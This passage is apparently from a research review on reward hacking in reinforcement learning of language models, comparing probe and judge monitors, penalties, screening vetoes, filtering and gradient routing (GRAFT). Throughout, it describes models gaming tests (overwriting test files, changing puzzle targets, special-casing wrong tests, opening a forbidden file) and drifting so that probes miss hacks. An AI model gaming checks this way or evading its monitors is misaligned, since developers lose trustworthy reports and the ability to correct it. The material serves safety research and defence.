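With the probe, hacking was rewarded more than honest work even before any evasion. With the judge, the two were rewarded about equally, so any fall in recall would have favored hacking. But hacking was also rewarded much more than honest work with the labels that were 70% right, and those labels still did no worse than the real monitors. Their errors were random, so no kind of hack was more likely than another to escape the veto, and training had no particular kind to favor.

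This makes a monitor's accuracy before training a poor guide to how well it will work. GLM 5.1, another judge model, had the same recall as Qwen3 235B on the validation data. But when the researchers trained against GLM 5.1, hacking was less common, and the models solved 19.4% of test puzzles, compared with 12.7% when trained against Qwen3 235B.

### Stronger signals and screening

Wong and colleagues then compared three ways of applying the same monitor. A *progressive* penalty grows in proportion to the monitor's score. A *thresholded* penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every flagged rollout. *Screening*, the veto, removes flagged rollouts before normalisation. They also varied the penalty size and the flagging threshold.

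To compare the penalties, they defined *monitor reward dominance* as the average size of the penalty divided by the rest of the reward, over the first 20 steps. If the rest of the reward averages 1.1 and one program in ten receives a penalty of 3.0, the ratio is about 0.27. Screening subtracts nothing from the reward, and they class it as the weakest of the three signals.

Greater dominance went with fewer runs that hacked or degenerated (r = −0.65) and with more drift (r = −0.24, where the minus sign means that the probe's scores fell further). Squaring these correlations shows that dominance accounts for about 42% of the variation in hacking and 6% of the variation in drift. A stronger penalty therefore predicts less hacking fairly well, but only weakly predicts how far the activations will shift.

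Under a penalty, any program scores better if it avoids a flag, and two of the failures are consistent with this. In the runs that degenerated under a heavy progressive penalty, a few useless programs escaped the penalty and scored above honest programs that failed and were flagged by the probe. Training then favoured useless programs until the model wrote little else. Drift averaged −0.62 in the degenerate runs with a probe.

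The other failure, in a run with a low threshold, looked like a success because the penalty suppressed hacking completely. At first, the probe flagged about 60% of all programs, all by mistake. By step 400, it flagged almost none, and drift had reached −0.2. But its recall on stored hacks had fallen from 89% to 48%, so if the model had started hacking later, the probe would have missed about half of the hacks.

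Screening with a probe produced no drift, possibly because a veto provides no negative examples. Under a penalty, a missed hack and a caught hack in the same group push the model in opposite directions. What they have in common largely cancels out, so the update pushes the model towards whatever made the probe score them differently. Under a veto, the caught hack is absent, so the update reinforces the missed hack as a whole. The study didn't test this explanation.

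Hacking still occurred in some of the screened runs through semantic evasion, because the update reinforced the kinds of hacks the probe had always missed. Screening brought no benefit with judges, which makes sense if its main advantage is preventing drift, since drift can't affect a judge that reads only text.

Hacking can also spread under a veto without any evasion, as it did in some of the runs screened with perfect labels.

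### Medical chat and biographies

Based on the coding results, Wong and colleagues recommend screening instead of a penalty when the monitor is a probe. They also recommend a threshold low enough to catch most hacks, even though it produces many false flags. They tested this advice on the other two tasks, where they also used easier training examples. For the judge, they kept the penalty and used a more capable model.

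In medical chat, the original probe penalty had not reduced sycophancy. The new combination reduced it by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. Performance fell by 1.2 points. Each change contributed, so screening accounts for only part of the improvement. The improved judge reduced sycophancy by 23.2 points with no loss of performance.

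The medical probe was a poor detector. At the threshold used for screening, it caught 75% of sycophantic answers in the validation data and wrongly flagged 48% of the others. A veto can tolerate that many false flags better than a penalty can. But the researchers chose this threshold using labelled examples from the medical task, which a developer facing an unknown hack wouldn't have.

In the biographies, the combination with a probe reduced hacking by only 9 points. Screening and easier examples each made the result slightly worse. The probe caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training, so screening would have left most of them in the update at full reward. It would also have removed the negative examples that a penalty would have provided. The share of true claims ended at 0.11, the same as in unmonitored training and below the original model's 0.23. The improved judge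 reduced hacking by 86.2 points, mostly because of the better model and lower threshold.

### Comparison with the December result

In *Steering RL Training*, penalties with a probe prevented hacking in all three runs, while screening with the same probe failed in one of three. These results seem to contradict the advice, but the December probe was trained on examples of this kind of hack, whereas the main coding probe in the November study was trained on deception in unrelated tasks.

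Wong and colleagues also built a probe like the December one, using hacks from three of their own unprotected runs. A penalty with this probe suppressed hacking, as in December. When they repeated those three runs with the penalty, they found no drift. In seven runs with new random seeds, hacking stayed suppressed, but drift averaged −0.32, at least as much as with the unrelated probe.

The December project reported its monitors' accuracy but not their drift, so its penalty runs could have weakened the probe in the same way without anyone noticing. Its runs were also half as long, which left less time for evasion. With only three runs per method, a difference of one failure could easily be due to chance.

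The two studies therefore suggest that a penalty based on a probe that detects the hack can suppress hacking well, but may make the probe less reliable. Screening leaves the probe's readings intact but doesn't stop the hacks it misses.

### Penalties that did less damage

Other experiments found that a penalty does not always ruin the monitor. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b on programming problems with three known loopholes. They used two monitors, an ordinary probe and RET, which compresses the history of the model's activations into a few numbers and computes a hacking score from them. They trained both monitors on synthetic examples of the three hacks before training the model, then kept them fixed.

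The researchers lowered the reward of flagged tokens and withheld the reward for passing the tests from heavily flagged answers, but they did not test a veto. Hacking stayed near zero for 720 steps in all three runs with each monitor. To check for drift, the researchers then fed 278 stored hacks through the trained models, and the monitors still flagged nearly all of them. The test favoured the monitors because the researchers knew the hacks in advance and had looked at outputs from a model that had already learned to hack when they set RET's threshold for flagging a whole answer.

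The monitors fared much worse when the researchers added the monitor's score directly to the training loss. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, explain the difference by splitting the gradient of the average monitor score *s* into two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \mathbb{E}\big[s\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta s\big]$$

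The first term changes which texts the model writes, and the second changes the score of a given text by altering the model's activations. A penalty on the reward uses only the first term, and a penalty in the loss can use the second. An eligibility veto uses neither, although it still affects which texts the model writes.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that with RET or the probe in the loss, the monitor no longer flagged any of the stored hacks by step 720. In a different task, Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to combine numbers into a target value. The prompt gave only a range for the target, and the exact value was in a file the model was told not to open. When gradients passed through the probe, its accuracy at recognising attempts to open the file fell from 98% to 57%, counting forbidden and permitted actions equally. When the researchers only subtracted the probe's score from the reward,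 accuracy stayed between 87% and 90%.

The penalties in these two studies caused little or moderate damage, while those of Wong and colleagues often caused substantial drift. One difference is how quickly the penalty worked. In the number task, it eliminated nearly all cheating within about ten updates, so the model had few hacks from which to learn evasion. On LeetCode, drift usually came after hacking had taken over, or when false flags were very common.

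Fel and colleagues also tested a veto, removing every rollout that opened the file before calculating the advantages. The veto prevented cheating in only one of three runs, while subtracting the probe's score prevented it in all three. Software can record exactly whether a rollout opened the file, so evasion is unlikely to explain the failures. As in the runs with perfect labels on LeetCode, the veto probably failed because it did nothing to discourage the hack directly.

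Another way to prevent drift is to run the text through a frozen copy of the model and apply the probe to the copy's activations. Training doesn't change the copy, so the model can lower its score only by changing what it writes. Training on this score can still make the model's answers worse. When Fel and colleagues used such a score as the whole reward for harmless answers, the original probe kept working through 400 updates on one model and 1,000 on another. But by the end, the models answered only 40% and 58% of safe questions, and their replies to harmful ones had become long and repetitive.

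A probe that has drifted can often be replaced. In the number task, a new probe trained on the changed model's activations classified 97–98% of cases correctly, even after training had passed gradients through the old one. The activations still contained the information, but in a form the old probe couldn't detect. Retraining the probe at intervals could therefore restore a monitor during a long run, if the developer has labelled hacks to train it on.

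## What the remaining rollouts can still teach

A developer who uses a veto assumes that leaving out the bad rollouts also removes their influence. This assumption can fail in three ways, even if the monitor stays reliable. The monitor may still miss some bad rollouts. Accepted rollouts may contain behaviour related to what the veto excludes, as when hacking slowly rose under perfect screening on LeetCode. And data that looks harmless may carry traits of the model that wrote it.

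### A few missed examples

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured how much hacking a few missed examples can cause. Their task is an arithmetic game in which the model must combine numbers such as 6, 83, 96 and 10, using each exactly once, to reach a target such as 57. The model returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks the solution. It can edit both, so it can pass by rewriting the test or changing the target. The training reward depends mainly on whether the returned test passes. A separate program, not used in training, checks the arithmetic against the original puzzle. An answer that passes the returned test but fails this check counts as a hack.

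Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's answers before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the returned test. o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and the filter kept those answers because it relied on the same flawed test. These hacks made up about 1.2% of the final data, fewer than 200 examples.

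After fine-tuning on this data, Qwen2.5-7B hardly ever hacked. GRPO training then rewarded every hack in full, and by the end the model hacked in 85.0% of its answers under ordinary sampling and in 96.3% when it always chose the most likely token. Reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning had not led this model to hack.

The examples also influenced how Qwen2.5-7B hacked. It almost always overwrote the test, one of the tricks o4-mini had used. Qwen2.5-3B, which found a hack during reinforcement learning without any fine-tuning, changed the puzzle's target instead. Fine-tuning on the same examples affected other models differently, and Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero.

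Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the share of hacks mattered by fine-tuning smaller models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. After reinforcement learning, Llama-3.2-3B hacked about 80% of the time whatever the share, though it reached that rate sooner when more of the examples were hacks. Qwen2.5-3B hacked about 19% of the time with the smallest share and roughly half the time with the larger two.

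A filter that catches most hacks could leave a similar amount of contamination. If 11% of the original examples were hacks and the monitor caught 90% of them, about 1.2% of the remaining data would be hacks. But the missed examples caused harm here in combination with a reward for hacking. A veto during reinforcement learning would have withheld that reward from every hack it caught, but not from those it missed.

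### Removing the examples or correcting the model later

Khalifa and colleagues then compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B. One removed every hack from the fine-tuning data. The others started from the contaminated model and changed the reward or the prompt during reinforcement learning.

| Remedy | Hacking | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Removing all hacks before fine-tuning | Near zero | About 78%, the highest |
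| Penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Mild instruction not to edit the test | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Strict instruction not to edit the test | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | Almost none once they removed the instruction | Fell early, then partly recovered |

The clean data worked even though reinforcement learning still rewarded hacks, because the model rarely produced one. Clean data wouldn't protect a model like Qwen2.5-3B, which discovers the hack without help.

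The penalties worked even though a hack still earned a higher reward than a failure. An honest success earned 1, a failure 0, and a hack 1 minus the penalty. If hacks are rare, a penalty of 0.75 puts a hack's reward below the average once the model solves more than a quarter of the puzzles, while a penalty of 0.25 does so only once it solves more than three-quarters. This fits the finding that larger penalties suppressed hacking better. The penalties also reduced hacking on other programming tasks. On the benchmark HumanEval, the share of hacks among answers that passed the visible tests fell from 38% to 15% as the penalty increased.

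The filter's success depended on exact labels, which are easy to get for arithmetic. Khalifa and colleagues point out that the filter needs those labels only once, on a fixed set of examples, whereas a penalty needs a detector throughout training. In their task the detector can be very simple, because every hack edits something the model should have left alone, and comparing the files reveals the edit. They recommend filtering where a one-time check is feasible and using a penalty otherwise. Few tasks offer either an exact check or such an obvious trace of cheating, so a filter used in practice would probably miss some hacks.

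### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

Exact labels are still only labels of one thing. In August 2025, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, made a model hack more by training it only on honest programs. They gave GPT-4o-mini small coding problems along with some test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass all the tests, a program needs a special case for the wrong one, and that special case is the hack. The experiment had three steps:

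1. The model reasoned about each problem and wrote a program under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests, even if that meant adding special cases. It hacked in 28% of its answers.
2. From ten answers to each problem, the researchers picked one that wasn't a hack, if there was one. A judge model did the grading. They then looked through the results by hand and removed two or three hacks it had missed, which left 146 examples.
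3. They fine-tuned the model on these examples with the system prompt removed.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. When the researchers kept the system prompt in the training examples, hacking went down instead.

The accepted programs were honest, but the reasoning before them often wasn't focused on an honest solution. Half of the accepted answers mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified one as wrong. The reasoning in one answer noted that a test expected 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0, and discussed building in a workaround, but the function that followed was correct. The filter accepted this answer because it checked only the program. The researchers conclude that training had reinforced thinking about hacks along with the honest code.

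One commenter questioned whether the programs were all honest, since a language model had graded them. The researchers replied that they had checked many by hand, and that they had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, which needed no judge because the model chose between an honest program and a special-cased one. Another commenter suspected that filtering had left mostly problems that are hard to hack, where the model can do little more than think about hacking. Choosing among ten answers per problem reduces this bias, but it can't help with problems where all ten were hacks.

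Several others accepted that the programs were clean but thought the filter should have checked the reasoning too. They took the experiment as evidence that the filter was too narrow, not that good data has a hidden effect. They proposed training on the programs alone, and one predicted that most of the increase would then disappear. The researchers agreed that this test would be valuable. Without it, nobody can say how much of the increase came from the reasoning.

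Tests on other models suggest that the visible text mattered. The same examples from GPT-4o-mini increased hacking in GPT-4o. They reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot, but every model still hacked more than it did after training with the system prompt kept in. A signal that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up would not have this effect.

A veto normally leaves the prompt unchanged, and hacking fell in that condition, so this result isn't evidence that an ordinary veto increases hacking. It matters more for developers who sample under one prompt and train under another. It also shows why developers have to define a bad rollout carefully. They could extend the veto to suspicious reasoning, but selecting on reasoning creates another opportunity for the model to evade the monitor.

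### Traits in data that looks harmless

Extending the filter only helps if something in the text reveals the problem. *Subliminal learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) is the transfer of a trait through data that doesn't mention it. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). One copy of a model, the teacher, gets a system prompt saying that it loves cats, and continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators. Another copy, the student, trains on the remaining lists without the system prompt. The student may then name cats much more often than before when asked about its favourite animal.

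Cloud and colleagues found this when the teacher and the student shared a starting model, and their theory explains why that helps. Suppose both start from the parameters θ₀ and the teacher has moved a small distance δ away from them. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*δ, where *J* is the matrix of derivatives that says how the output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, it moves in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*δ. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's own change is

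$$\delta^{\top} J^{\top} J\,\delta = \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap is never negative, whatever the input is about. Imitating the teacher on number lists therefore moves the student's parameters partly in the direction that gave the teacher its preference for cats, or at least not against it. If the student starts from different parameters than the teacher, its derivatives are different and the overlap can be positive or negative.

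The condition is not strict. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small Pythia models on number lists and counted the runs in which the student favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
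| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Chance alone would rarely have put more than about 2% of the runs in the last row above every comparison. So some transfer happens between different models, but it is usually tiny.

Even with a shared starting model, the effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable parameters to a frozen model. The effect was strongest when that set was medium-sized and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. In one setting, the student's answers mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time with the prompt used in training, but 12.9% with an empty one. But Tang and colleagues got transfer in a Pythia model while training all its parameters, so LoRA isn't always necessary.

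Number lists are an artificial way to pass on a trait, but *Imprinting* (2026) found that student models also pick up a teacher's attitude to harm from ordinary answers to tasks.

In reinforcement learning, the model that generates the accepted rollouts also trains on them, so the requirement of a shared starting model is always met. But this alone doesn't strengthen a hidden trait. A model that imitates an unselected sample of its own current output doesn't change on average, for the same reason an ordinary baseline has no average effect on the update. A trait can grow only if the reward or the selection of rollouts favours it.

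In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether the reward can pass a judge's preference on to the student. They trained small models with GRPO to write invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model with a preference for one animal, and it scored each answer by the likelihood it assigned to the text. In 17 of 48 combinations of model, animals and type of text, the student's own preference shifted towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small. Typically, the relative likelihood of two animals' names differed by about 7% between students whose judges preferred different animals. The transfer disappeared when the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges. They detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family.

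A judge that vetoes rollouts also favours some over others, so it too could in principle pass on a preference. A yes-or-no flag leaves less room for this than a detailed score, and Kim and Choi did not test such a flag. Missed hacks are a more pressing problem for a developer trying to stop reward hacking, because they receive a large reward.

### Gradient routing

A veto gives up whatever a flagged rollout could have taught. Ward and colleagues use that information to build up a part of the network that they later delete. Their method, GRAFT, adds two small groups of neurons, called adapters, to every layer of a model whose original parameters stay fixed. Each training step works like this:

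1. With both adapters switched on, the model writes rollouts, and the monitor flags some of them.
2. Unflagged rollouts update both adapters.
3. Flagged rollouts update only the *forget* adapter, at double strength.
4. With only the *retain* adapter switched on, the model also attempts a separate *anchor* task, ideally one without a loophole. These rollouts update the retain adapter.

After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter. The anchor task is included because the model would otherwise never practise without that adapter.

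A flag works like a veto for the retain adapter, but the combined model that writes the rollouts still learns the flagged hacks, and the doubling keeps it learning them at full speed. Without the doubling, a flagged rollout would have only about half the effect of an unflagged one, because it changes one adapter instead of two. Undetected hacks would then have an advantage, and the monitor would act like a mild penalty. AdamW's scaling would largely cancel the doubling, so Ward and colleagues base that scaling on the gradients as they would have been without routing.

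The baseline is the mean reward of the unflagged rollouts, but the standard deviation is computed over the whole group. In the earlier group of eight, the honest successes and failures get advantages of +1.33 and −0.67, the same as after recentring. The two hacks also get +1.33, but they update only the forget adapter. If the monitor flags every rollout in a group, the baseline reverts to the mean reward of the whole group.

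### Routing compared with penalties and filtering

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on *Countdown-Code* with Qwen3-8B, which hacked 4.7% of the time after fine-tuning on the contaminated data. Their monitor caught every answer that replaced the test with one that always passes, but none that changed the puzzle or removed only the rule about using each number once.

On this task, a penalty made the model switch to a hack that the monitor missed. The penalised model removed the rule in about 26% of its answers, and a developer relying on this monitor would have noticed nothing wrong. When the researchers chose the best baseline model by the reward and the flags a developer could see, they picked a penalised model that hacked 28% of the time.

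With GRAFT, the combined model replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers. Deleting the forget adapter reduced hacking of all kinds to 1.6%, and the remaining model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model. When every rollout updated both adapters, deleting one still left hacking at about 22%, so the low rate depended on the routing. When only half the prompts allowed hacking, GRAFT had a smaller advantage over other methods, and inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT.

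Ward and colleagues' only comparison of GRAFT with filtering during reinforcement learning used six toy tasks and a model with 135 million parameters. Models trained with filtering or penalties still hacked at high rates, mainly using undetectable hacks. Models trained with GRAFT hacked least, but its anchor step penalized flagged rollouts, so the result doesn't show how routing alone compares with a veto. When the researchers lowered the monitor's recall in stages, down to 10% of the detectable hacks, models trained with GRAFT hacked less than those trained with the penalty at every level but often did worse at the intended task.

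They also compared it with filtering in a fine-tuning experiment, where Qwen3-32B learned from recorded rollouts of coding agents. Half of these rollouts were hacks, and the monitor had labelled a random fifth of the hacks. Removing the labelled hacks only reduced the share of hacks from 50% to 44%. After training on the remaining rollouts, the model hacked more often than under almost any other method.

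A perfect filter did better, but the resulting model still hacked about 30% of the tasks when a prompt told it to, the same rate as before training. The model trained with GRAFT never hacked when given that prompt, and it solved as many tasks honestly. A perfect filter can keep hacks out of the training data without weakening a tendency the model already has. The researchers note that refusing such an instruction may not be desirable. Without the prompt, GRAFT had no clear advantage over a perfect filter, and each method had only one training run.

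Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why routing might also reduce hacks that the monitor misses:

- A model that already earns full reward from a detectable hack has little to gain from finding another. On *Countdown-Code*, the undetectable hacks never took off. A veto or a penalty removes this easy reward, which leaves undetected hacks as the most profitable ones.
- The forget adapter may already make a missed hack likely, in which case reinforcing it changes the retain adapter less.
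- An update from a missed hack may mostly strengthen features that the forget adapter has already developed.

The first can't explain the fine-tuning results, because the model doesn't choose what it trains on during fine-tuning. The researchers describe their evidence for the other two as limited.

### What routing costs

The developer has to let the model hack throughout training. That is harmless in a number puzzle, but an agent with access to real systems could do damage before anyone deletes the forget adapter. The hacking can also spread. On a version of LeetCode it hadn't trained on, the combined model hacked 39.6% of the time, compared with 11.5% for the starting model. Deleting the adapter lowered the rate to 9.9%.

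Hacks may also displace honest solutions. In one version of a sorting task, the model tried to hack even on prompts where hacking earned nothing, so there were no honest successes to reinforce. GRAFT couldn't fix this because it leaves the reward unchanged, and a penalty did slightly better. When honest successes do occur, they train both adapters, so deleting one may remove some useful skills along with the hacks.

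The method also requires an anchor task without loopholes, which can be hard to find. Leaving out the anchor step made no significant difference on *Countdown-Code* but reduced performance to almost nothing in two of the toy tasks.

Finally, what the forget adapter learns from detected hacks has to carry over to undetected ones. In a toy addition task, Ward and colleagues swapped the hacks that the monitor could and couldn't detect, and the final model hacked about 60% of the time. They also chose tasks where penalties were known to fail, and in reinforcement learning they used simple rules as monitors instead of language-model judges. Their results therefore don't show how often a developer would do better with routing than with a penalty.
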